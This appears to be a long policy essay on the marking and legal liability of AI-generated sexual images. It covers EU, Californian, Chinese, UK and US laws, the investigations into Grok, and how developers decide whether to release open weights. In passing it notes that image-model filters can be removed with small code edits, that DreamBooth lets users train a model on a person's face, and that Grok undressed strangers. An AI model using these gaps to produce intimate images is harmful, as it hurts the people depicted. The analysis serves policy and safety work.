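The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, commits signatories to marking images with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata criteria. Together, the marks and detectors should withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as this is technically feasible. Signatories must also assess removal and forgery of the marks. But the code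 sets no numerical passing score, and companies may test against their own benchmarks until common ones exist.

Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free of charge. They can publish a specification, release software or run an online service. This choice affects security, since the BitMark forgery relied on querying the detector and forging the token-based marks required a copy of the checker's network. An online service that limits the number of queries reveals the least to an attacker. But people have to upload their pictures to it, so Bontcheva and colleagues require the service to delete them immediately after checking them.

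The final code is less strict on open-weight developers than the first draft was. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the December 2025 draft suggested that these developers encode marks in the weights during training. The final text only encourages model developers to provide watermarking at the model level. Signatories must normally forbid users to remove metadata marks, but those using a free and open-source licence need only alert users to the practice in the documentation. The code also waives its rules on protecting signing keys where local use makes protection impossible.

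Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI systems, such as a chatbot or an image service, and not general-purpose models as such, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A company that downloads FLUX weights and builds a public website around them has to mark the pictures, whatever FLUX's developer, Black Forest Labs, did. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from other duties but not from Article 50, so a complete image program for download can also fall under it, though a file of weights alone probably doesn't.

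Maris (2026), a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned whether requiring open-source models to mark their output was feasible, but thought that limiting the duty to models placed on the market should solve the problem. The European Commission gives its own interpretation in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It approved their content on 20 July, but they apply only from their formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

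California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The act covers images, video and audio, and requires companies within its scope to add a hidden mark, offer users a visible label and run a free public detector. The summary of the amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, describes a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. That qualification is important because researchers have easily removed some watermarks.

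The statute's threshold of 1 million monthly users, which Counsel Stack reproduces, fits a hosted service better than a downloaded model, because OpenAI can count ChatGPT's users but nobody knows how many people ran a copy of Qwen-Image last month. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so breaking one duty for a year could cost about $1.8 million. It also reports that Senate Bill 1000, pending in August 2026, would remove the threshold.

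The licensing rules also fit open-weight models awkwardly. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a company within the Act's scope must require its licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If it learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A developer could do that with a business customer, but it is hard to see how it could do so under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and lets people modify the model as they like.

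The Act will affect open weights more directly from 1 January 2027, when websites that offer model weights to Californians for download may no longer knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required marks. National Law Review confirms that the definition covers sites offering source code or weights, as Hugging Face and Civitai do. A bare set of weights can't attach signed metadata, and it adds a watermark only if somebody has trained one in. The hubs may have to decide whether publishing marking code beside the weights is enough. If so, users will be able to delete the code, and the duty will change little on private machines. Otherwise, the rule could put more pressure on developers to build watermarks into their decoders than anything in the European code.

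Starting the same day, the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.3.1* (2026) requires large social platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and to tell users when it reliably indicates an AI origin. This requirement suits C2PA better than SynthID, whose specification isn't public. It could close much of the gap that The Washington Post found, but only for images uploaded with their metadata intact.

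China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require services to put a visible label on many kinds of AI content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A service may leave out the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must then keep a record for at least six months. Alibaba therefore has to mark the pictures its assistant makes for the public in China. It is unclear from the Measures what Qwen Chat has to do for users abroad.

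Chinese platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If the label is missing but the user declares the picture AI-made, the platform marks it as possibly generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of generation, it marks the picture as suspected of being generated. The Measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

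A person in China who generates a picture with downloaded weights and keeps it private isn't offering a service, so the duty to mark doesn't apply to them. If they post the picture on a platform, they have to declare that it is AI-made. The platform can't rely on the model having marked the picture, so if the user lies, it has to detect unmarked AI images itself.

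## Who is legally responsible

Laws that require AI images to be marked apply to harmless images as well as abusive ones. When an image is abusive, legal responsibility may also fall on the user who requested it, the company that ran the model, the hub that hosted the model's files or the developer that trained it. Several of the most relevant rules took effect only in 2026, months after people had used Grok on X to make images of strangers undressed.

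### Users

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime. Since 6 February 2026, creating one of an adult without their consent, or asking someone else to create one, has also been a crime, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. These offences apply equally to someone who types a request under a stranger's post on X and someone who runs Qwen-Image at home. Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, explains that the picture must look like a photo or film of the person, so an obvious cartoon doesn't count.

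American federal law focuses on publication. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, publishing a realistic fake nude without consent is punishable by up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one is also a crime. Making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it private is not a crime under this Act, though some states criminalize it.

The European Union leaves most questions of legal responsibility to national criminal law. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publicly spreading fake sexual images of a person where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish someone who makes such an image but never shares it.

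The laws also differ on which pictures count as intimate. In Britain, a picture of someone in only their underwear can qualify. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's new ban on nudification tools generally require exposed intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the swimwear and underwear pictures that Grok made in January would therefore fall outside both.

### Assistants and social networks

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms for user content to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. X is clearly a platform for user content, but ChatGPT probably isn't, because its main purpose isn't to let users share content with one another.

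The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains a similar 48-hour duty and requires companies to stop people uploading the image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

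Removal duties help only after someone has posted the picture, and it can spread widely on a social network within 48 hours. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires very large platforms to assess in advance how their services could spread illegal content and to reduce the risk.

Britain's Online Safety Act has similar duties, but it was designed for social networks and search engines. Ofcom concluded early in 2026 that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the stand-alone Grok app, although it could investigate X. The 2026 Act lets ministers close this gap. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the government could extend many of the existing duties to providers of AI services.

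In the United States, the federal law Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a company whose own model generated the image. xAI's position would be harder to defend than an ordinary forum's because Grok both generated the images and posted them.

### Hubs, modifiers and developers

Two new British offences apply to tools. One, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". It has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. A company's directors can be personally guilty if they agreed to the crime or knowingly let it happen.

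The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the thing was for that use. An adapter whose maker advertises it for undressing people would clearly qualify. A general model such as FLUX 3 Image Klein almost certainly wouldn't, even though some people will misuse it. An adapter that draws realistic nudity and has no stated purpose is a harder case. Its maker could escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person depicted, which is difficult for somebody who uploads a file and has no further involvement.

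The other offence concerns tools made or adapted to create CSAM. It carries up to five years in prison and, unlike the intimate-image offence, also covers possession. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marks this section as not in force. AI-made CSAM is already illegal in Britain. The new offence would let police act against someone who has such a tool but no images. The government's factsheet on the Act mentions a web page with links to modified models of 128 named abuse victims. It also says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who adapt models for abuse.

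Both offences protect a model hub that stores a user's file without knowing what it is, provided the hub removes it promptly once it finds out. A hub that ignores a clear report could lose this protection. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty covers images but not the models that make them, so a victim could use it to have a fake nude removed from a hub's gallery, but not an adapter trained on their face.

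The EU ban, which covers non-consensual intimate material and CSAM, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission confirms. It applies to AI systems intended to make such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes text that extends the ban to systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, if the result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification.

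The rule on inadequate safeguards could apply to a general image program with open weights. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to its prohibitions. However, this ban applies to systems, as the marking rules do. It therefore clearly covers a public website built around downloaded weights, but perhaps not a file of weights alone.

Whether a downloadable program breaks the rule depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter can hardly be significant, so a program that relies on such a filter may well break the rule. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of pictures probably is significant. Loading a ready-made adapter from a hub is harder to classify because someone other than the person who made the picture did the difficult work. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January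 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The explanatory recitals in the European Union's amending regulation list data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. A developer of open weights can use only some of these after release. The recitals allow for this by calling for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example. A developer could, for instance, publish a safer version and withdraw the old one. The training-data filtering and concept suppression that Black Forest Labs describes for FLUX.2 would probably count in its favour, while a developer that did neither would have far fewer safeguards to show a regulator.

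In the United States, Arkansas has gone furthest towards holding developers responsible. Its Act 827 lets people sue the developer of an image model that lacks reasonable safeguards. Such a law can apply to a general open-weight model because the claim depends on the safeguards, not on whether the developer intended abuse. Courts would still have to decide whether a filter that users can delete is a reasonable safeguard. Minnesota's law bans technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture of a person, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

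| Law | What triggers it | Would it reach a general open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence on intimate-image generators | a reasonable person would think the tool was for this use | unlikely, unless someone adapts or markets it for abuse |
| UK offence on CSAM generators (not in force) | someone made or adapted the tool for this use | no, but it would reach an abusive modified version |
| EU ban | abusive purpose, or foreseeable abuse without adequate safeguards | possibly, as part of a system |
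| Arkansas Act 827 | no reasonable safeguards | yes |
| Minnesota ban | the tool adds realistic intimate parts | unclear for weights; xAI fears it covers Grok |

The EU's maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which is less than a single violation in Minnesota could cost it.

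### The proceedings over Grok

The new British and European laws on tools weren't in force in January 2026, so regulators have had to apply older rules on platforms and personal data to what happened that month.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case had reached the decision stage by Ofcom's update on 14 October, but Ofcom seems not to have made a final decision by early December. Any ruling will concern X's duties as a social network and won't settle what the makers of image models owe to victims.

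The European Commission opened its DSA case later in January. It had not decided the case by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had failed to assess an obvious risk. None of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok, and one describes the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". X might argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle studied how the companies and products fit together and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. That seems right at least for Grok's public account, which replied to people inside X's threads.

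Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. If the staffing figure is right, it could help to show that X's precautions were inadequate for the risk.

She is too confident that the case involves at least 23,000 CSAM images, because that estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate included images of children in swimwear. The Commission would have to establish how many were illegal, but it wouldn't need a large number to find that X should have assessed the risk before adding an image editor to every post.

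Data protection authorities can investigate how the images are made, because turning someone's photo into a sexual image involves processing their personal data, in Grok's private app as well as on X. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened inquiries in February 2026, and neither seems to have announced an outcome. X is also under criminal investigation in France. According to a press report that Vergnolle cites, prosecutors there suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

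California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and spread of the images. Victims have also sued. The writer Ashley St. Clair argued in New York that Grok was an unreasonably dangerous product, a theory that comes from cases about faulty goods. Other plaintiffs have accused xAI of training its model on CSAM and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". No court appears to have given a final judgment on these allegations.

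After nearly a year, the best-documented mass misuse of an image assistant had apparently led to no final penalty in any of the main cases. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another ban or better enforcement of its existing laws. The DSA could have covered the images on X, but it would do little about a nudification app too small to count as a very large platform, so the new ban adds some protection.

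### When nobody runs the service

Every case over Grok depends on a company that keeps records, earns money and responds to inquiries. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, only the user and whoever supplied the files can be held responsible. The EU's ban on using such systems exempts purely private use, and European data protection law has a similar exception for household activities. Criminal law still applies, but police can enforce it only if they learn that the image exists.

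Authorities often learn that someone has generated an illegal image only when the user shares it or threatens somebody with it. The Crime and Policing Act lets British border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Their scan takes about 15 seconds but, according to the government's factsheet, finds only known images. Officers will therefore miss newly generated images unless the device also contains known material that triggers a full examination.

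Foreign suppliers may also be hard to penalise. The British offence on nudification tools covers acts abroad by UK nationals and organisations, but not by foreign developers. Prosecutors might still argue that a foreign developer who publishes weights abroad supplies British users partly in Britain. The EU ban applies to foreign companies that put systems on the European market, but a fine is unlikely to deter an anonymous uploader with no assets in Europe.

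One day after the EU's ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This mostly shows that the operators hadn't withdrawn voluntarily. A fairer test will be whether authorities can get the sites blocked or cut off from payments over the next year.

National laws can still affect a foreign hub that wants to comply. Civitai blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 because of the Online Safety Act. The block cut casual British users off from a large source of abusive adapters and a great many harmless models, but anyone with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, could get round it.

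### Permission to test

A developer that tests whether its model can make CSAM may commit a crime if the test succeeds, so Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses instead.

Britain's solution, also in the 2026 Act, is the Technology Testing Defence, which lets the government authorise particular organisations to possess CSAM generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. Developers can't authorise themselves. The offence has built-in defences for police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but none for a company testing its own product.

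Under the EU regulation, the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so the legality of testing may vary among the 27 member states. The ban also requires safeguards that "demonstrably" prevent abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer in a country without a clear defence might therefore have to prove that its safeguards work without being allowed to run the most direct test.

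US federal law doesn't seem to have a general exception that lets developers generate CSAM to test a model, so they have to test with lawful substitutes.

### Free speech and overbreadth

xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law is the main test of the free-speech objection. The company sued the state's attorney general on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harmful kind. Minnesota replied that the law is narrowly tailored to non-consensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

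A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September. He relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the ban by 2 October. Neither ruling settles whether the law is constitutional.

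Part of the objection is that penalties for rare errors could lead companies to block legitimate images. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT showed a forbidden picture for about one in 190 sexual prompts. If a company with that error rate received 1,000 nudification requests from Minnesota, and every miss counted as a violation, it could owe about $2.6 million. It might refuse all nudity, including life drawing and medical images, because no classifier can tell whether the person in a photo has consented.

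The European ban deals with this better, since it requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of general systems. It also covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and excludes consensual images, cartoons and medical uses. EU lawmakers cite these limits to argue that the ban's interference with free expression is proportionate. A satirist could still make a cartoon of a naked politician, but not a convincing fake photograph.

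Someone could also use a false request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act to suppress a lawful picture. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, which gives them a strong incentive to delete the picture before checking the claim. The Act requires the person complaining to state in good faith that the image is non-consensual. Unlike the older US system for copyright complaints, however, it gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the removal.

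The Constitution limits American law on CSAM. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real child, although images of identifiable children and legally obscene images remain punishable. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin applied an older precedent on private possession to the case of a man accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home but allowed the charges of producing and distributing them, and the government appealed. If the ruling stands, generating such images at home would still be a crime, but prosecutors might have to prove who made them.

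## Whether and how to release the weights

Police and regulators usually act after someone has made an image, but a developer can act earlier, when it decides who gets the weights. In 2022, two companies with similar models made opposite decisions four months apart.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and ran it only on its own servers. Kamachee and colleagues describe how the company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. OpenAI admitted a few hundred people at first, began inviting a million from a waiting list in July and opened registration to everyone in September. It defended the slow start as a way to learn how people used the system and fix problems before admitting more users.

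Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for download in August 2022. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that the technology would spread anyway, that other developers' caution was paternalistic, and that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally. The company took precautions, including a licence, a beta test and a filter for sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues conclude that none was a substantial barrier to abuse.

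They know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals, though researchers did get some sexual pictures past its filters. Stable Diffusion 1.x became the main tool for making intimate images of individuals. The difference is probably real, but outsiders would have had more trouble finding abuse of DALL-E 2 because only OpenAI could see its logs.

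Much of the damage came from techniques developed outside Stability AI. At first, people mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. From September 2022, a fine-tuning technique called DreamBooth let users train a model to generate a new face from three to five photos, so anyone with a few pictures online could become a target. DreamBooth needs the weights, so outsiders couldn't use it on DALL-E 2. A developer that publishes weights has to guess what other people will build on them, which is much harder than testing the model itself.

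### Between a service and a free download

Developers now use several arrangements between these two.

| Option | Who can get the weights | What the developer can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | nobody outside, except by private contract | change the filters, ban users, withdraw the model | FLUX 3.1 Image |
| Staged access | nobody at first, the public later | fix problems found before publication | FLUX 3 |
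| Research-only weights | anyone who accepts the terms, or approved researchers | sell or refuse permission for commercial use | Qwen-Image-2.1 |
| Restrictive licence | anyone who accepts the conditions | act against deployers it can identify | FLUX.2 [dev], Krea 2 |
| Permissive release | anyone, for any purpose | very little | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B |

Staged access gives a developer time to see what people attempt before it gives up control of the model. The developer can run a beta test, or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, where it can see what they try to teach the model. Black Forest Labs announced early access to the FLUX 3 model family on 23 July (*FLUX 3*, 2026). The company launched the image service at the start of October and promised the weights within weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing*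 (2026). It published the weights of the smaller FLUX 3 Image Klein on 15 October.

Two weeks is very little time to learn from a public launch and retrain a model, although the company had already had nearly three months to learn from early access. Other developers may do even less. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the technical reports for any of the ten open-weight video model families they reviewed. They also note that staging is harder for academics and small companies than for large companies.

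"Research-only" can mean that the developer approves each researcher, or that anyone can download the files after promising not to use them commercially. Approval is stricter but depends on every recipient keeping the files private. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to researchers before its public launch, and copies leaked within days. Meta's language model LLaMA also leaked in 2023. A promise not to use the model commercially is a weaker safeguard than approval because it doesn't rule out noncommercial abuse, such as making fake nudes of a classmate.

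### What a licence can do

A licence changes the behaviour of people who have something to lose by breaking it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter [klein] models, allows only non-commercial, non-production use, including for modified versions. Businesses have to buy a separate licence. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require these customers to use content filters and to make a further agreement before offering the model to others through an API.

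Krea's licence is similar. It also forbids users from removing watermarks or provenance marks, and it gives examples of acceptable filters. One is the CompVis safety checker, which Stable Diffusion users could switch off with a small change to the code. A company that installs the checker and leaves it on has complied, but the licence has no practical effect on someone who deletes it at home.

Licences give the developer grounds to complain. Black Forest Labs monitors the developer community for misuse and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that abuse its models. A hub or hosting company may act on such a request even if the uploader is anonymous. A lawsuit would be less certain to work, partly because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are produced by an automatic process. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it,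 and not someone who got the files from a friend.

The developer can also add a small obstacle to downloading the weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists FLUX.2 [dev] as "gated" on Hugging Face, which usually means users must log in and accept the terms. This records who downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, but not who received a copy later.

Under Apache 2.0, the developer gives up nearly all of this. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) describes the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] as "fully open, no restrictions". The company's least restrictive licence thus covers the FLUX.2 models that need the least hardware. Removing the model's filter does not breach the licence, although using the model to make NCII may still be a crime.

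Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein under a new "FLUX Kommunity License" instead of Apache 2.0. The announcement doesn't summarise the license, so readers shouldn't assume that either set of FLUX.2 terms applies. The change can't affect the older models, since people who have FLUX.2 [klein] 4B can keep using it under Apache 2.0 indefinitely.

### Counting only the harm a release adds

An image model can be dangerous without its release making much difference, if people could already do the same things with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It asks for the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do, and has six steps:

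1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, without the open model.
3. List the existing defences against that threat.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The fourth step depends on what abusers would do if the developer kept the weights. Suppose that N people would misuse the new model and make an average of a images each. If the developer doesn't release it, a fraction s of them would use another tool instead and make b images each, while the rest would give up. The number of images that the release adds is

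N·a − N·s·b = N·(a − s·b)

Suppose 1,000 people abuse a new model and make 10 images each, and 900 of them would otherwise have made 8 images each with an older model. The release then adds 10,000 − 7,200 = 2,800 images. The added harm isn't necessarily negligible when most abusers have an alternative, because better tools can increase the number of images they make and some people act only when it's easy. The calculation also leaves out realism, which can make each image more harmful.

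**Intimate images.** Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied their test to NCII and concluded that open image models had added real risk. That was surely true of Stable Diffusion in 2022. Skilled people could already make fake nudes with Photoshop, and specialised apps existed, but the results took effort or looked fake. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online threats, found that discussion threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. This figure counts threads rather than images, and some of the growth may reflect publicity, but the increase is consistent with the other evidence.

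By late 2026, abusers will already have Stable Diffusion and thousands of adapters for it, so releasing a text-to-image model no better than the existing ones would probably add little to what they can do. A good editing model could add more, because it can work from one photo of the victim without an adapter. The defences are also weak, since a takedown comes after people have seen the picture and an "AI-made" label doesn't undo the humiliation.

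For **CSAM**, the most important difference between open and closed models is detection. A careful hosted service scans uploads, refuses such requests and reports users, so offenders have a strong reason to work on their own machines. Kamachee and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, treat open weights as a key driver of this material. Offenders already have older models, so a new release mainly adds realism and convenience, but greater realism makes it harder for investigators to tell which children are in danger.

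The evidence on CSAM is weaker than the evidence on adult images, because the reporting organisations can't say which models offenders used and developers often can't legally run the most direct tests. I would still set a higher bar for release on CSAM, because the harm is severe and users lose no legitimate images when a model can't produce it, although preventing it may mean removing lawful images from the training data.

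Open weights seem to add little to the risk of political fakes. Closed assistants make better pictures, anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph for free, and Wang and colleagues found hardly any models advertised for political misinformation. Open weights mainly give a forger privacy and unmarked files. Those could matter in a particular case, but withholding the weights would probably prevent very few election fakes.

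The test becomes weaker over time because each developer compares its model with what is already available, including earlier developers' releases. If ten releases in a row each raised the total harm by 5 per cent, each might pass as a small addition, yet the total would rise by 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Comparing every release with what was available in a fixed year would show the accumulation, but it would also attribute the harm added by the other nine developers to the latest one.

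### Release is permanent, but so are earlier releases

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't withdraw every copy of a model if someone discovers a flaw after release. Beenga's *flux2 klein 4b mirror*, for example, is an exact copy of a FLUX.2 model, kept so that Beenga can rebuild its own software if the original is "moved, gated or withdrawn". The mirror's page recommends the original because it will receive any corrections. Keeping such a copy is sensible engineering, but it means that a withdrawal would mostly fail even among well-intentioned users.

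A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so uncertainty is a reason to wait, provided that the delay produces information, for example from fine-tuning tests. Waiting can also reduce the benefits of a release, because a model can lose much of its value to legitimate users within months as better ones appear. Abusers seem slower to switch to newer models, since most of the modified models on the hubs still descend from Stable Diffusion. The harm from a release may therefore outlast many of its benefits.

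Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, the common reply that capable models are already available and one company's restraint can't change that. They expect that having to make extra effort will deter casual offenders, as with hub bans. Safeguards in popular models also reduce accidental explicit pictures and help keep abusive uses marginal.

They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a public collection of links to web images with their captions, appeared in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. Cleaning the dataset before its release would have done far more good than cleaning it two years later.

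This seems right for models that bring a new ability. Kamachee and colleagues are mainly concerned with video, which they think reached in 2025 the threshold that images had crossed in 2022. The argument is less convincing for a still-image model that resembles five others. The developer's safeguards can keep that model from making matters worse, but somebody who wants an unsafe model will download one of the others.

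### Closed models fail too

The Grok episode shows that closed weights do not prevent misuse on their own. Kamachee and colleagues looked at xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, in November 2025. Its share of the search results in sexual forums on Reddit was 0.58 times its share in ordinary AI forums, compared with 1.39 for Alibaba's open-weight model Wan. By that measure, Grok was abused less than Wan. Weeks later, people were using Grok's image editor to digitally undress thousands of strangers.

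The number may have been right when they collected it. Closed weights give one company the power to prevent abuse, but the model's safety then depends on how that company is currently using that power. Safety can worsen sharply after one product launch. It can also improve quickly, as it did on X in January once the company tightened its filters. Nobody could have made that correction to a million downloaded copies.

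### Power, privacy and research

This concentration of power is also a reason to favour openness. If a few companies run all the good image models, they decide which pictures everyone else can make, what it costs, and whether a government's request to block something succeeds. Black Forest Labs calls open research and development the basis of competition, innovation and security in AI. Its founding team contributed to three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, so the total isn't a count of users, but a service would still have a great deal of use to replace.

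Open weights protect privacy because users can edit images without sending them to another company. A hospital can edit patients' pictures on its own computers, and a family can retouch photos of its children on a laptop. Black Forest Labs advertises FLUX 3 Image Klein for teams that have to keep their data on their own infrastructure. Abusers get the same privacy, and no technical setting can limit it to legitimate users.

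Research gains a lot from open weights. Creţu, Li and their colleagues could test filtering and concept suppression because they could train or alter the models themselves. Outsiders couldn't have done this with DALL-E 2. Approved access would probably serve researchers less well, because it lets a company choose its critics and leaves out people without a known institution. A short delay would do this research little harm, since much of it still uses Stable Diffusion versions from 2022. Refusing to release any newer designs would set it back more, because many of the older defences don't work well on them.

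Some lawful adult expression also depends on open models, because many hosted services refuse nearly all nudity. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual pictures as it does to make NCII. Removing nudity from the training data therefore makes a model less useful to a painter of nudes or an adult performer editing her own photos.

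A hosted service could in principle allow such uses and check a performer's identity before editing her photos, whereas a downloaded model can't check anything. That makes a permissive adult service a better compromise than unrestricted weights, though users would have to trust the company with intimate pictures and proof of identity. The service would also be unavailable to anyone whose government or payment processor doesn't allow it.

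### Whether restraint helps a careless rival

If a careful developer stops publishing, its users may move to a less careful one. Black Forest Labs hints at this when it calls itself the only European or American lab releasing leading open-weight models for visual generation and describes its rivals as China's largest technology firms. (Krea, an American company, now publishes weights too.) Its FLUX.2 models did far better than those rivals' models in tests it commissioned, so a market without FLUX might well have weaker safeguards on average.

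Ordinary customers and abusers choose models differently. A design studio that loses access to FLUX may switch to Qwen-Image, and the only consequence for safety is that an employee's odd request goes to a model with weaker safeguards. Someone running a nudifier never preferred the safer model. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, hobbyists who wanted to make such images largely stayed with 1.x.

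In the formula above, a release reduces harm only if a is smaller than s·b. That can happen with casual users who take whatever is popular and give up after a refusal, but not with people who compare models by how useful they are for abuse. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer a well-safeguarded release to a poorly safeguarded one, but only a weak reason to release at all.

### How Black Forest Labs and Alibaba decide

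Black Forest Labs gives the fullest public account of how an image developer made its release decision. It had the testing firm Cinder run the FLUX.2 tests on other companies' open-weight models too, and said this was to help assess marginal risk. After seeing the results, it chose non-commercial terms for the larger FLUX.2 models and Apache 2.0 for the smallest.

These tests cover only part of Kapoor and Bommasani's framework. They leave out fine-tuning and don't estimate how many abusers would switch models. The comparison also judges a model against its rivals, so a model could pass because the others are bad. Safety may not have decided the licences, since charging businesses for the larger models while giving away the smallest is also a good way to make money.

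Cinder also evaluated both versions of FLUX 3 Image Klein, according to Move the Needle, but Black Forest Labs doesn't seem to have published results like those for FLUX.2. The company hasn't announced a public download of its newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image.

Alibaba began with permissive releases and has become more selective.

| Model | Launched | Public weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | yes | Apache 2.0 |
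| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | early 2026 | not at launch | – |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | July 2026 | no | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | yes | research, with a separate commercial licence |
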